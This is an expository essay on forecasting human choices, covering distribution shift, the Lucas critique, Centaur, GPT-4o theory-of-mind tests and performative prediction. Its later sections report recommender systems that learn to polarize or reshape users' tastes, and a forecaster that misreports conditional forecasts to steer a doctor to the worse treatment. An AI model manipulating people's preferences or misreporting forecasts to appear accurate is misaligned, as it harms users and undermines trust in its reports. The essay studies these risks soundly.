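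Then Victor's doctor prescribes tablets that interact badly with green tea and tells him to stop drinking it. The shop expects to sell him nine boxes over the next ten weeks and sells him none, while its forecast for Ruth stays as accurate as before. If the manufacturer had instead spoiled the flavor, Ruth would have stopped buying and Victor would have continued. Someone who knew both customers' reasons could have predicted which one the shop would lose in each case, even if neither event had happened before.

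Machine-learning researchers call this a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it is used in. Sometimes the mix of situations changes but people respond to each one as before. If Ruth buys less tea in hot weather and the summer is unusually hot, P(*X*) has changed but P(*C* | *X*) has not. In Victor's case P(*C* | *X*) has changed, because he chooses differently even though everything the shop records about him is the same.

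The difference depends partly on what the forecaster records. If the shop kept notes on medical advice, Victor's new instructions would be a new value of *X*. If it also had records of many customers whose doctors had told them to give something up, it could predict that Victor would stop even if it didn't know why he had started. Reasons are therefore most useful for predicting the effects of changes that the records don't cover.

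### The Lucas critique

In a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past behavior are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's behavior depends partly on the policy they expect.

Suppose a country's firms expect 2 percent inflation. In years when prices rise faster than that, firms mistake the increase for stronger demand and hire more people, so each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A model fitted to those years predicts that holding inflation at 4 percent will keep unemployment a point lower. But once firms expect 4 percent, they no longer mistake it for stronger demand. Hiring returns to its old level, and the country has higher inflation with the same unemployment as before.

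An economic model may forecast very well until the government acts on its forecasts. Lucas wanted economists to derive behavior from things that a policy should not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. This is a strong argument for modeling reasons when situations change, but it works only if the economist has found the stable parts. Tastes can change too, as they seem to with habit-forming apps. An economist with a mistaken theory of why firms hire could also predict worse than one who had no theory and extended last year's trend.

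### Martians, lookup tables and mixed motives

Lucas was concerned with economists, who have limited data, but philosophers have asked whether reasons would matter to a predictor without limits. In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who know physics so well that they can predict what people do by calculating how particles move, without thinking of people as having beliefs or desires. When a stockbroker decides to buy 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he gives the order.

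Dennett argues that Martians who could predict human behavior from physics alone would still miss something real. A stockbroker could place the same order with quite different movements, or have someone else place it, and the effect on the market would be the same. An observer who sees only particles doesn't see what those alternatives have in common. Dennett also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner and will pick up some wine. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation and can't understand how the human did it with so little calculation.

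The Martians, who track particles, would predict Victor's purchases correctly before and after his doctor's warning, so a forecaster doesn't strictly need a model of his reasons, even when his situation changes. But a letter, a phone call or a word from the pharmacist could each have stopped him, because each would have carried the same warning. A shop that can't track particles has to find what these messages have in common some other way, and thinking about what Victor believes and wants is an easy way to do it.

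In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. It could pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. A similar table could list what Victor would do in every possible situation, and it would forecast perfectly without representing his reasons. Nobody could build this table, because if 300 yes-or-no facts might affect him, it would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real forecasters have to summarize, and a good summary of what Victor does may well resemble a list of his reasons. Block's case shows only that accurate forecasts don't guarantee a model of those reasons.

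Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is about explaining actions. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Victor has come to like green tea but still buys it only because his doctor advised it. He has two reasons to buy it and acts on one. Davidson argued that the reason he acts on is the one that causes the action.

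Predicting what a person would do under changed conditions doesn't always reveal the reason he acts on now. Suppose Victor buys a tea because his doctor advised it. If the doctor withdrew the advice, Victor might notice how much he likes the tea and keep buying it. A forecaster could predict this correctly and wrongly conclude that the advice had never been his reason. Knowing what caused a person's behavior may not be enough to identify his reason either. In a later paper, Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the man's fall, but he didn't let go for that reason.

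### Theories and algorithms in competition

Psychologists and economists can test how much a theory of choice improves prediction by comparing it with algorithms that use no such theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports an open contest to predict how people choose between gambles. Contestants could train their models on 210 choice problems and had to predict the average choices in 60 new ones.

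The organizers supplied a psychological model called BEAST, which assumes that people respond mainly to a gamble's average payoff and the chance that they will regret picking it. The winning entry, later named BEAST-GB, fed BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind them into a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Each score below is the number of people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

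| Entry | Rank among 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST-GB, theory and machine learning | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry with theory and no machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry without any theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The first two did not differ significantly, but the entry without theory did significantly worse than the winner. The training dataset was small, which favors theory. Plonsky and colleagues later reported that BEAST-GB also outperformed deep learning on large datasets, and the 2025 journal version of *Predicting human decisions* recommends anchoring forecasts in behavioral theory even when data are plentiful.

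Theories of choice don't always give the most accurate predictions. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports that a neural network predicted people's moves better than the leading theories did in a dataset of more than 90,000 decisions from over 2,400 simple games. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable, so in that case accurate prediction came first and helped produce the explanation.

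BEAST is also a theory of people in general. It includes a tendency to avoid regret, but not what a particular gambler hoped to do with the money. Its success shows that knowing how people generally choose improves forecasts when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that forecasters need to know each person's reasons.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested how well models predict choices when the situation changes. They used experiments in which people put a price on a gamble, for example by saying that a 50 percent chance of $100 is worth $40 to them. The researchers fitted two economic models and two general-purpose algorithms to some groups of participants, then predicted the prices given by other groups.

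When the training and test data came from the same group, the algorithms predicted slightly better than the economic models for most groups. To compare forecasts for a new group, the researchers divided each method's error by the smallest error that any of their methods could achieve when fitted to that group directly, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. Scores mostly ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, one of the economic models, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, one of the algorithms. The random forest could transfer to a new group as well as the theory did, but its bad cases were much worse.

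This is partly because a random forest predicts by averaging outcomes in its training data. If the highest price in that data is $95, it will never predict more than $95, even for a gamble on $1,000. An economic model is a formula, so it can be applied to any stakes.

When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had priced the same gambles, the economic models lost their advantage and all the methods transferred about equally well. So the economic models helped when the gambles were new (a change in P(*X*)), but not when different people priced the same gambles differently (a change in P(*C* | *X*)). As far as the shop's records go, Victor's case is of the second kind, because a theory of how people generally weigh money against risk can't tell the shop that his doctor has called.

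### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices with little built-in theory, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama, Meta's openly available language model, and trained it further to predict each participant's next response in written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts covered more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices.

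Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The table converts their scores into the average probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made. (This is a geometric average, which punishes confident mistakes.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
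|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also did best when the researchers changed the experiment, although the changes were fairly mild. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the training data already included games with more than three slot machines.

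Several researchers doubt that Centaur predicts choices by modeling how people think about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when Xie and Zhu removed the task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models once they removed the record of earlier choices.

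Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered its input in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the participant's key presses, or replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. Each change made Centaur's predictions worse, so it does use the description of the task. But with the instructions deleted or replaced, it still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, and with only the key presses it did so on two.

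Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The test with the false order is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and the transcript showed them pressing other keys as well as J, so a sensible forecaster would also have ignored the order. The test with only key presses is stronger evidence, because a forecaster that doesn't know there are any trees can't be relying on a participant's reasons for planting one.

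*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting someone's next choice from producing a believable series of choices. It discusses a game with two slot machines, A and B, in which A pays out more often at first and then, without warning, B does. If a player picks A for 53 rounds, notices the change and picks B for the remaining 47, a forecaster who always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. If the same rule is used to play the game, starting with A, it picks A for all 100 rounds, even after B starts paying out more often.

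Centaur showed a milder form of this weakness. It predicted the choices of simulated players better than Llama did, but when each system played by itself, Centaur's switch to the better machine was weaker, and in some runs it never switched. The researchers also found that in another game, Centaur predicted people well but didn't reproduce how their choices changed with the number of rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported good results on that game, but they compared other features of play, including points earned (about 54 for Centaur and 53 for people), which can be similar even when the choices differ.

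*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for thought. That objection matters to psychologists who want a theory, but less to someone who only wants forecasts in familiar situations. Centaur can predict people's choices better than specialists' theories do, while relying heavily on what those people did a moment ago. Results from Namazova and colleagues suggest that it may be unreliable when the rewards change and it has no record of human choices to follow.

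### Checking forecasts against explanations

A forecaster that uses a model of people's reasons should be able to predict what someone will do from what he wants and believes, and to infer what he wants or believes from what he did. Its predictions and inferences should be consistent, because both come from the same account of how minds produce behavior, which psychologists call a *theory of mind*.

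Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether the answers given by GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's flattering update, were consistent with one another. In their story, a man called Jason wants a piece of fruit. A closed box is beside him and a covered basket is fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about what is there. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o assigned to his choosing the box or the basket for all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his likes and the actual contents.

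These predictions were sensible, in that they agreed best with a simple model of a rational person who considers what he likes, what he believes and how far he has to walk. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to check GPT-4o's explanations against its predictions. This is the calculation that raised from 50 to 86 percent the chance that the commuter couldn't stop playing his game.

Suppose Jason believes that a box holds oranges and a basket holds apples. A system predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 0.90 if he likes only apples, 0.05 if he likes both fruits and 0.01 if he likes only oranges. He walks to the basket. If the three possibilities were equally likely at first, the chance that he likes only apples is now 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.01), or 94 percent. A system that made those predictions but put the chance at 50 percent when asked directly would be inconsistent.

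GPT-4o's direct answers fitted its predictions poorly. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) found no positive correlation between the inferences implied by the model's predictions and those it gave directly. In an equivalent story about a film festival, with genres in place of fruit and a 90-minute wait in place of the walk, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

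Changing the story also changed the answers, though the logic was identical. Predictions of what Jason would do about fruit correlated at 0.48 with the corresponding predictions about films. The correlation was 0.78 for inferences about beliefs but only 0.18 for inferences about desires.

The researchers also applied a more lenient test, which checked only whether the beliefs and desires GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. In the film story, the inferences passed 81 to 89 percent of the time. Muchovej and colleagues still describe the predictions and inferences as unrelated, which seems too strong. Random choices of mental states would pass only about half the time, because there were two possible actions and the researchers used each equally often. A perfect score may also have been impossible, since if Jason thinks the box beside him holds both fruits,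 no preference on the list explains why he would walk to the basket.

The study covers a single model released in May 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly but didn't test any. The result does establish that a system can predict actions well even if its explanations don't match its predictions. If a company asked such a system why a customer had bought something, the answer might have little to do with how the system had made its forecast.

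### What robust forecasting requires

The tests so far involved particular systems and particular changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove more generally that any agent, whatever its design or training, must have learned a *causal model* of its environment if it keeps doing well across a large enough range of shifts.

A causal model represents which things influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. Correlations are not enough for this. If people buy both umbrellas and tea when it rains, umbrella sales help predict tea sales, but giving away umbrellas won't sell more tea.

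For a forecaster, the agent's decision is the forecast and its score is accuracy. The theorem then requires the following:

- The forecast must not affect the choice it is about.
- The best forecast must depend on the circumstances. If Ruth bought tea whatever happened, the forecaster could always be right without learning anything about her.
- The forecaster must do well under changes to each thing that influences the choice, and under random mixtures of those changes, and it must know which change has taken place.
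- It must forecast as well as possible, or nearly so. If it falls slightly short, its causal model may be slightly wrong, and for small shortfalls the error grows roughly in proportion.

Even then the result holds for almost all environments, not all, because effects can cancel out exactly by coincidence.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose that Victor's doctor has softened the warning, and an outsider wants to know how likely Victor is now to buy tea. She can see only the forecaster's answers, "buy" or "not buy", but she can ask about imaginary weeks in which the shop has a known chance, *q*, of running out of tea. A good forecaster will answer "buy" as long as (1 − *q*) × P(buy) is more than one half. If its answer changes when *q* reaches 0.375, then P(buy) must be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. By repeating this with stronger warnings, a worse flavor or a higher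 price, the outsider can work out how each affects what Victor does.

This supports the claim that forecasters need more than past patterns when situations change. They need a causal model, but it does not have to be a model of the person's reasons. Dennett's Martians have a causal model of particles. Block's table would also satisfy the theorem if it covered every shift, because an outsider could recover the causes from its entries even though the machine only looks them up. For a shop or a website, the relevant causes will often include beliefs and desires, since these explain why so many different events have the same effect on a customer.

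The required range of shifts is also demanding. Centaur coped with magic carpets, but that is far from coping with every change to everything that affects a choice. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that on less demanding tasks, where an agent aims only at the immediate next step, it can perform perfectly without learning how its actions change the world.

### Causes of a choice and good reasons for it

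A forecaster that met all the conditions and knew every cause of Victor's purchases would know that his doctor's advice gave him a belief about his heart and that this belief made him buy green tea. It might still not know whether green tea is good for hearts.

The theorem guarantees only that an agent learns about things that affect its score. If the agent is scored on accuracy, those things are the causes of what Victor buys. They include the advice but not the tea's real effect on his heart, as long as he can't feel that effect and nobody tells him about it. He would buy the same amount whether the tea was protecting his heart, doing nothing or slowly damaging it, so a forecaster could leave the effect out of its model and lose no accuracy under any change that left Victor equally unaware of it.

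If the tea gave him palpitations and he stopped drinking it, the palpitations would become a cause of his choices, and a robust forecaster would have to account for them. A causal model of choice therefore includes harms and benefits to the extent that people notice and respond to them. It would be least informative about slow or hidden harms, such as the losses of the retired man who is pleased with his financial adviser. This dependence on what people notice is close to Hausman's condition that choosers must have true beliefs about their options.

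Even when the model includes the palpitations, it represents them as something that makes Victor stop buying. It doesn't establish whether they are bad for him or whether they matter more than the comfort of a hot drink. Even a complete account of how his purchases respond to every change would fit many different sets of goals, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, different pairings of a planner and a reward function can produce the same behavior. His actual goals might also not be good for him.

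Someone who sells useless heart remedies may understand very well why his customers buy them. He knows that they are frightened, which symptoms worry them, and which words will make them trust him, and he can adjust his sales forecasts when a newspaper runs a story about heart disease. This knowledge would be just as accurate if the remedies worked. A pharmacist who has never met Victor couldn't predict what he will buy next week, but she could tell him whether green tea is safe with his tablets.

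## Forecasts that change the choices they forecast

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the choice it is about. That holds if a shop estimates Victor's tea purchases and never acts on the estimate. But if the shop emails him a coupon because the estimate is high, or puts the tea beside the till, he may buy tea partly because of the forecast. A ranked feed works this way continually. It moves a post up when it predicts a high chance of a reply, which makes the user more likely to see the post and reply. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it affects the outcome it is about. Such a forecast can become accurate by changing the person, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that anyone understood him beforehand.

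### Whether a published forecast can be right

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never yield a valid economic forecast, because any forecast that people took seriously would cause activity that changed the result (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). If a respected institute forecasts a coffee shortage in March, people stock up in February, and the March market then differs from the forecast.

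Two replies appeared in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast can attract voters to the likely winner or to the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and distinguished private forecasts, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. All three argued that a correct public forecast exists in principle if the outcome responds *continuously*, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

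Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast *f* of a candidate's share of the vote, and *R*(*f*) is the share she then gets. Her result can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if *R*(*f*) changes without jumps, at least one forecast must match the result it produces. For example, if some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, *R*(*f*) might be 0.72 − 0.2*f*. Publishing 0.7 would then give her 58 percent of the vote, but publishing 0.6 would give her exactly 60 percent.

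This argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it or how much publishing it would change the outcome.

### A lunch app that becomes right

Suppose an office canteen's app shows each customer the chance that they will order the lasagna. When no percentage is shown, one customer in five orders it. The percentage makes the dish more tempting, so if the app shows a chance of *f*, the real chance is 0.2 + 0.6*f*.

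The developers begin with a forecast of 20 percent, based on records from before the app displayed any forecast. Once customers see "20 percent", 32 percent of them order the lasagna. The developers conclude that the forecast was too low, retrain on the new records and display 32 percent, and then 39.2 percent order it. The next round gives 43.5 percent. Each retraining closes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 50 percent. When the app displays 50 percent, exactly half the customers order lasagna, and further retraining changes nothing.

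The forecast is now exactly right, and lasagna is two and a half times as popular as before, but the developers haven't learned whether lasagna is good for the people eating it. The private forecast of 20 percent was also exactly right before anyone saw it, so the developers can't use accuracy to judge which canteen serves its customers better.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general description of such cases in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Machine learning usually assumes that records come from one fixed distribution. They let the distribution depend on the predictor. If θ stands for a predictor's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of people and choices that results from putting that predictor to use. The *loss*, ℓ(*Z*; θ), is the penalty for the predictor's error on one record, *Z*. A predictor's average loss on the data that it helps to bring about is its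 *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice in this formula because changing them changes both the forecasts and the people. A predictor can therefore be best in two senses, which ordinary machine learning can treat as one. A predictor is *stable* if no other predictor would do better on the data that the first one produces. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each predictor is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

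For the lunch app, let the loss be the squared error, counting an order as 1 and no order as 0.

| Displayed chance | Customers who then order | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The 50 percent forecast is stable, but it produces a larger error than any other number the app could display. The error is lowest when the app displays 0 or 100 percent. Both forecasts are false, but they make customers easier to predict, because four in five then do the same thing. A company that cared only about this error would have no reason to prefer a canteen where most people eat lasagna to one where most people don't.

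Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable predictor if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the predictor, γ how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. With squared error and one displayed number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the canteen, ε is 0.6.

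With a stronger response, retraining can fail even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose the percentage puts customers off, and the chance of an order is 1.1 − 1.2*f*, cut off at 0 and 1, where *f* is the displayed forecast. Displaying 50 percent would be correct. But developers who start at 60 percent and retrain repeatedly will go to 38, then 64, then 33, then 71, and eventually swing between 0 and 100.

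Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal predictors lie close together when people respond weakly to the predictions. In the canteen, their bound on the gap is 1.2, which is uninformative because the scale only runs from 0 to 1. If the display had a tenth of the effect, the bound would be 0.12. Retraining is therefore a reasonable way to keep a forecast close to optimal only when the forecast has little influence.

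### People who do the opposite

Otto hates being predictable. If the app gives him a 50 percent chance or more of ordering lasagna, he orders something else, and if it gives him less than 50 percent, he orders lasagna. No number the app could display is therefore correct, and retraining it moves the forecast back and forth between 0 and 100 percent forever. Perdomo and colleagues describe the same case mathematically. The 1954 argument doesn't apply to Otto because his choice changes abruptly at 50 percent.

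Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how a forecast can be correct even when it changes the choices that determine the outcome. Their example is a forecast of Covid cases. If the forecast is high, officials impose social distancing and cases stay low. If it is low, they do nothing and cases rise, so a single forecast is wrong either way. But a forecaster can publish two conditional forecasts, one of few cases with distancing and one of many cases without it, and both are correct whatever officials decide. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and when nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

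When a forecast is about someone's choice, it is less obvious what to condition on. The canteen could keep a private note that Otto orders lasagna if the app displays a 40 percent chance that he will, and refuses it if the app displays 60 percent. The note is correct as long as he never sees it. The canteen could also tell him that he will be sleepy by three if he has the lasagna and alert if he has the soup. This forecast is much more useful to him, and his choice can't make it false, because it predicts what follows from each option rather than which one he will pick.

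A forecaster may gain by misreporting conditional forecasts. Suppose a doctor gives whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of recovery, and the true chances are 50 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the doctor chooses the first treatment, and the forecaster's average squared error is 0.25. If he claims that the first has only a 1 percent chance, the doctor chooses the second, and his error falls to about 0.05. Nobody catches the lie, because no patient gets the first treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that the standard ways of rewarding accuracy generally fail to elicit correct forecasts once the forecasts affect what happens. One of their remedies ties the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out. That would stop him from steering the doctor to the worse treatment, but someone must first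 decide what counts as a good outcome.

Medicine also has cases where the more accurate forecast is the less beneficial one. In their review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe hospitals that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up with high-risk patients, which can prevent readmission. If 100 patients each have a 40 percent risk and the follow-up halves it, about 20 come back instead of 40, and the forecast looks badly wrong because staff acted on it. By contrast, when the forecast is that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the forecast look accurate.

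### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo (2025) returns to Morgenstern's question in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* but asks for a weaker kind of correctness, called *calibration*. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. He proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that are calibrated in nearly this sense, even if people's responses jump suddenly as the forecast changes, provided that the outcomes stay within a fixed range and the forecasts don't alter the other information about each person. The method corrects its forecasts each round based on past errors, then uses the forecast from a randomly chosen past round.

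Randomizing the forecasts works even for someone like Otto. If the app displays 50 percent on half the days and 49.9 percent on the other half, he orders lasagna only on the 49.9 percent days. Over the year he orders it half the time, in line with the average forecast. But the forecast is wrong on each kind of day taken separately, so the guarantee covers only checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

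Perdomo also shows that such a guarantee can be of little use. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50 percent than the forecast, so a forecast of 30 percent produces 31 and a forecast of 80 produces 79. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50 percent and slightly more will be calibrated. But because he forecasts about 50 percent in every case, his forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens, and their average squared error is about 0.25. If he had always forecast 0, the event would have happened 1 percent of the time and his error would have been 0.01. Always forecasting 100 percent would have worked equally well.

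Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer people as well as match what they do. This is right about accuracy, but his example shows that accuracy can't be the only aim. A forecaster who follows his advice must choose whether the event almost always or almost never happens, and the error is 0.01 either way. He also says that the choice of loss should reflect broader goals.

### Displayed ratings and ranked results

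Seeing a predicted rating changes the rating people give. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to rerate films. The researchers showed predicted ratings for some of the films and deliberately set some predictions too high or too low. Users' new ratings moved toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found the same effect in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), where participants rated television programs immediately after watching them. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, and it grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had distorted the predicted rating.

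A site that displays predictions will tend to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, the site predicts 4, and she moves two-fifths of the way toward the prediction. She gives it 3.4, so the site records an error of 0.6 instead of 1. The next version of the system trains on the 3.4.

She may have enjoyed the film more because she expected to, in which case the prediction raised her experienced utility a little and arguably benefited her. Or she may have enjoyed it as much as she would have without the prediction, and only rated it differently. The ratings alone can't show which happened, and the difference matters to anyone who treats ratings as evidence of what people like.

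Position bias has a similar effect without any number on the screen. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring how far a firm can change what people do by changing its algorithm, and applies the measure to an earlier study of search advertising. In that study, moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks from about 233 to 281 per 10,000 showings, an increase of 21 percent. The study used existing records, but Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran an experiment on web search, *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that quietly rearranged their search results, and the arrangement had a substantial effect on where they clicked. If a search engine puts pages first because it predicts people will click them, the placement itself causes some of the clicks it then records.

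### The sleep reminder

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how a system can learn from its own influence, using a field experiment on one of China's largest video platforms. For eight days in the spring of 2022, the platform tried to get people to go to bed by showing them short, friendly videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late. Between one and five in the morning, it raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and stopped doing so for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. This changed at most one of the 400 or so videos that a typical user receives each day.

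Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. In the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the reminder group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks later, after the reminders had stopped, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Only 18 percent of the reminder group received a reminder, so the estimated effect on the people who saw one because of the campaign is far larger, about 93 percent more late-night use in the first week.

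The researchers' explanation is that the reminders gave the recommendation system evidence about users' tastes that it had lacked. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown some users videos with celebrities in them, so there was little evidence of whether they liked such videos. With the new evidence, the system began recommending related material. The share of games, anime and sports in people's feeds rose, and the share of cars and books fell. Users also watched more of what the system recommended, which is consistent with its predictions having improved. Time spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking didn't control, stayed the same.

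This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because it comes from patterns in the feeds. The main rival explanation is that the celebrities worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Luo and colleagues point out that recommendations rose most for the categories closest to celebrity entertainment, while people became more willing to watch what they were offered in every category, which an advertisement for one category shouldn't cause. Some details fit the account less well. The share of games had risen as much by the campaign week as it did in the following weeks, so either the system adjusted within days or something else also contributed. The researchers also expected the biggest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are in that direction, but the differences are barely larger than their margins of error.

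Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between content and what users truly prefer, which again relies on the revealed-preference assumption. The platform had launched the campaign because it thought late-night screen time was bad for people. If it was right, what its system learned made the system both better at predicting what users would watch and worse for them. The experiment can't show whether the platform was right, because it measured time on the app and not sleep or well-being.

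### When predictable people are worth more

In that experiment, staff changed the feed and the system learned from the results. A system could also find such changes by itself if they improved its performance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a predictor's performative risk into two parts, *learning* and *steering*. Learning is the predictor's error on people as they are now, and steering is how much that error changes because people respond to its predictions.

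Suppose the canteen app displays a forecast of 50 percent and half the customers order lasagna. The developers consider displaying 100 percent. On current customers, that forecast would have an average squared error of 0.5, twice the present 0.25, so ordinary retraining would reject it. But displaying it would lead more customers to order lasagna, which would lower its error from 0.5 to 0.2. Retraining on current data never finds this improvement, though a system that tries different forecasts and keeps what works best over time might.

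Suppose a video service recommends twenty clips to a new user. She watches any clip from a varied mix with probability 0.6, so the mix yields 12 views on average. At first she watches an angry commentator's clips with probability only 0.4, but after five recommendations she has acquired a taste for him and watches the other fifteen with probability 0.8, which yields 14 views on average. A system rewarded one clip at a time would always choose the mix, while one rewarded for total views would start with the commentator and end up with a user whose behavior is easier to forecast.

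In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh used standard methods to train a recommender of political content on simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that fitted their new views succeeded more reliably. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it, and penalizing it for moving them beyond limits set in advance. One possible limit is based on how preferences would have drifted without the system. In their simulations, recommenders that stayed within such limits avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

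The remedy requires deciding which changes are acceptable. Even without a recommender, people's tastes would drift toward some bad things, and a good teacher moves their tastes far from where they would have drifted. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and other colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can change what people want. For example, a system could serve the wishes a person has at the start or the ones she ends up with. Each of the eight either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the system too cautious to be very useful. The paper suggests that there may be no straightforward solution.

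All of those systems learned on simulated users, as did the ones Williams and Carroll trained on feedback. Experiments with real people support parts of this account. Displayed predictions shift people's ratings, an item's position shifts clicks, and a real recommender seems to have picked up a lasting change in people's viewing from one late-night clip. None of these experiments shows a deployed system learning to change people's tastes because the new tastes were more profitable or easier to predict. An outsider would find that hard to detect, since a company's records look much the same whether its system learned that a user likes angry commentators or made her like them.

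### Advice also changes choices

A doctor tells a smoker that he will probably be dead by sixty if he keeps smoking, and he stops. Her forecast changed his choice, which makes it performative. Perdomo calls this kind of influence "a feature, not a bug", since people forecast disease to prevent it. An objection to performative forecasts is a bad one if it also condemns the doctor's.

Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two attitudes to the problem. On the *appraisal* view, a forecast's influence can be good, and forecasters may use it. On the *mitigation* view, they should work out how people will respond and correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let forecasters' values damage the credibility of their forecasts and the second may lose the benefits of influence.

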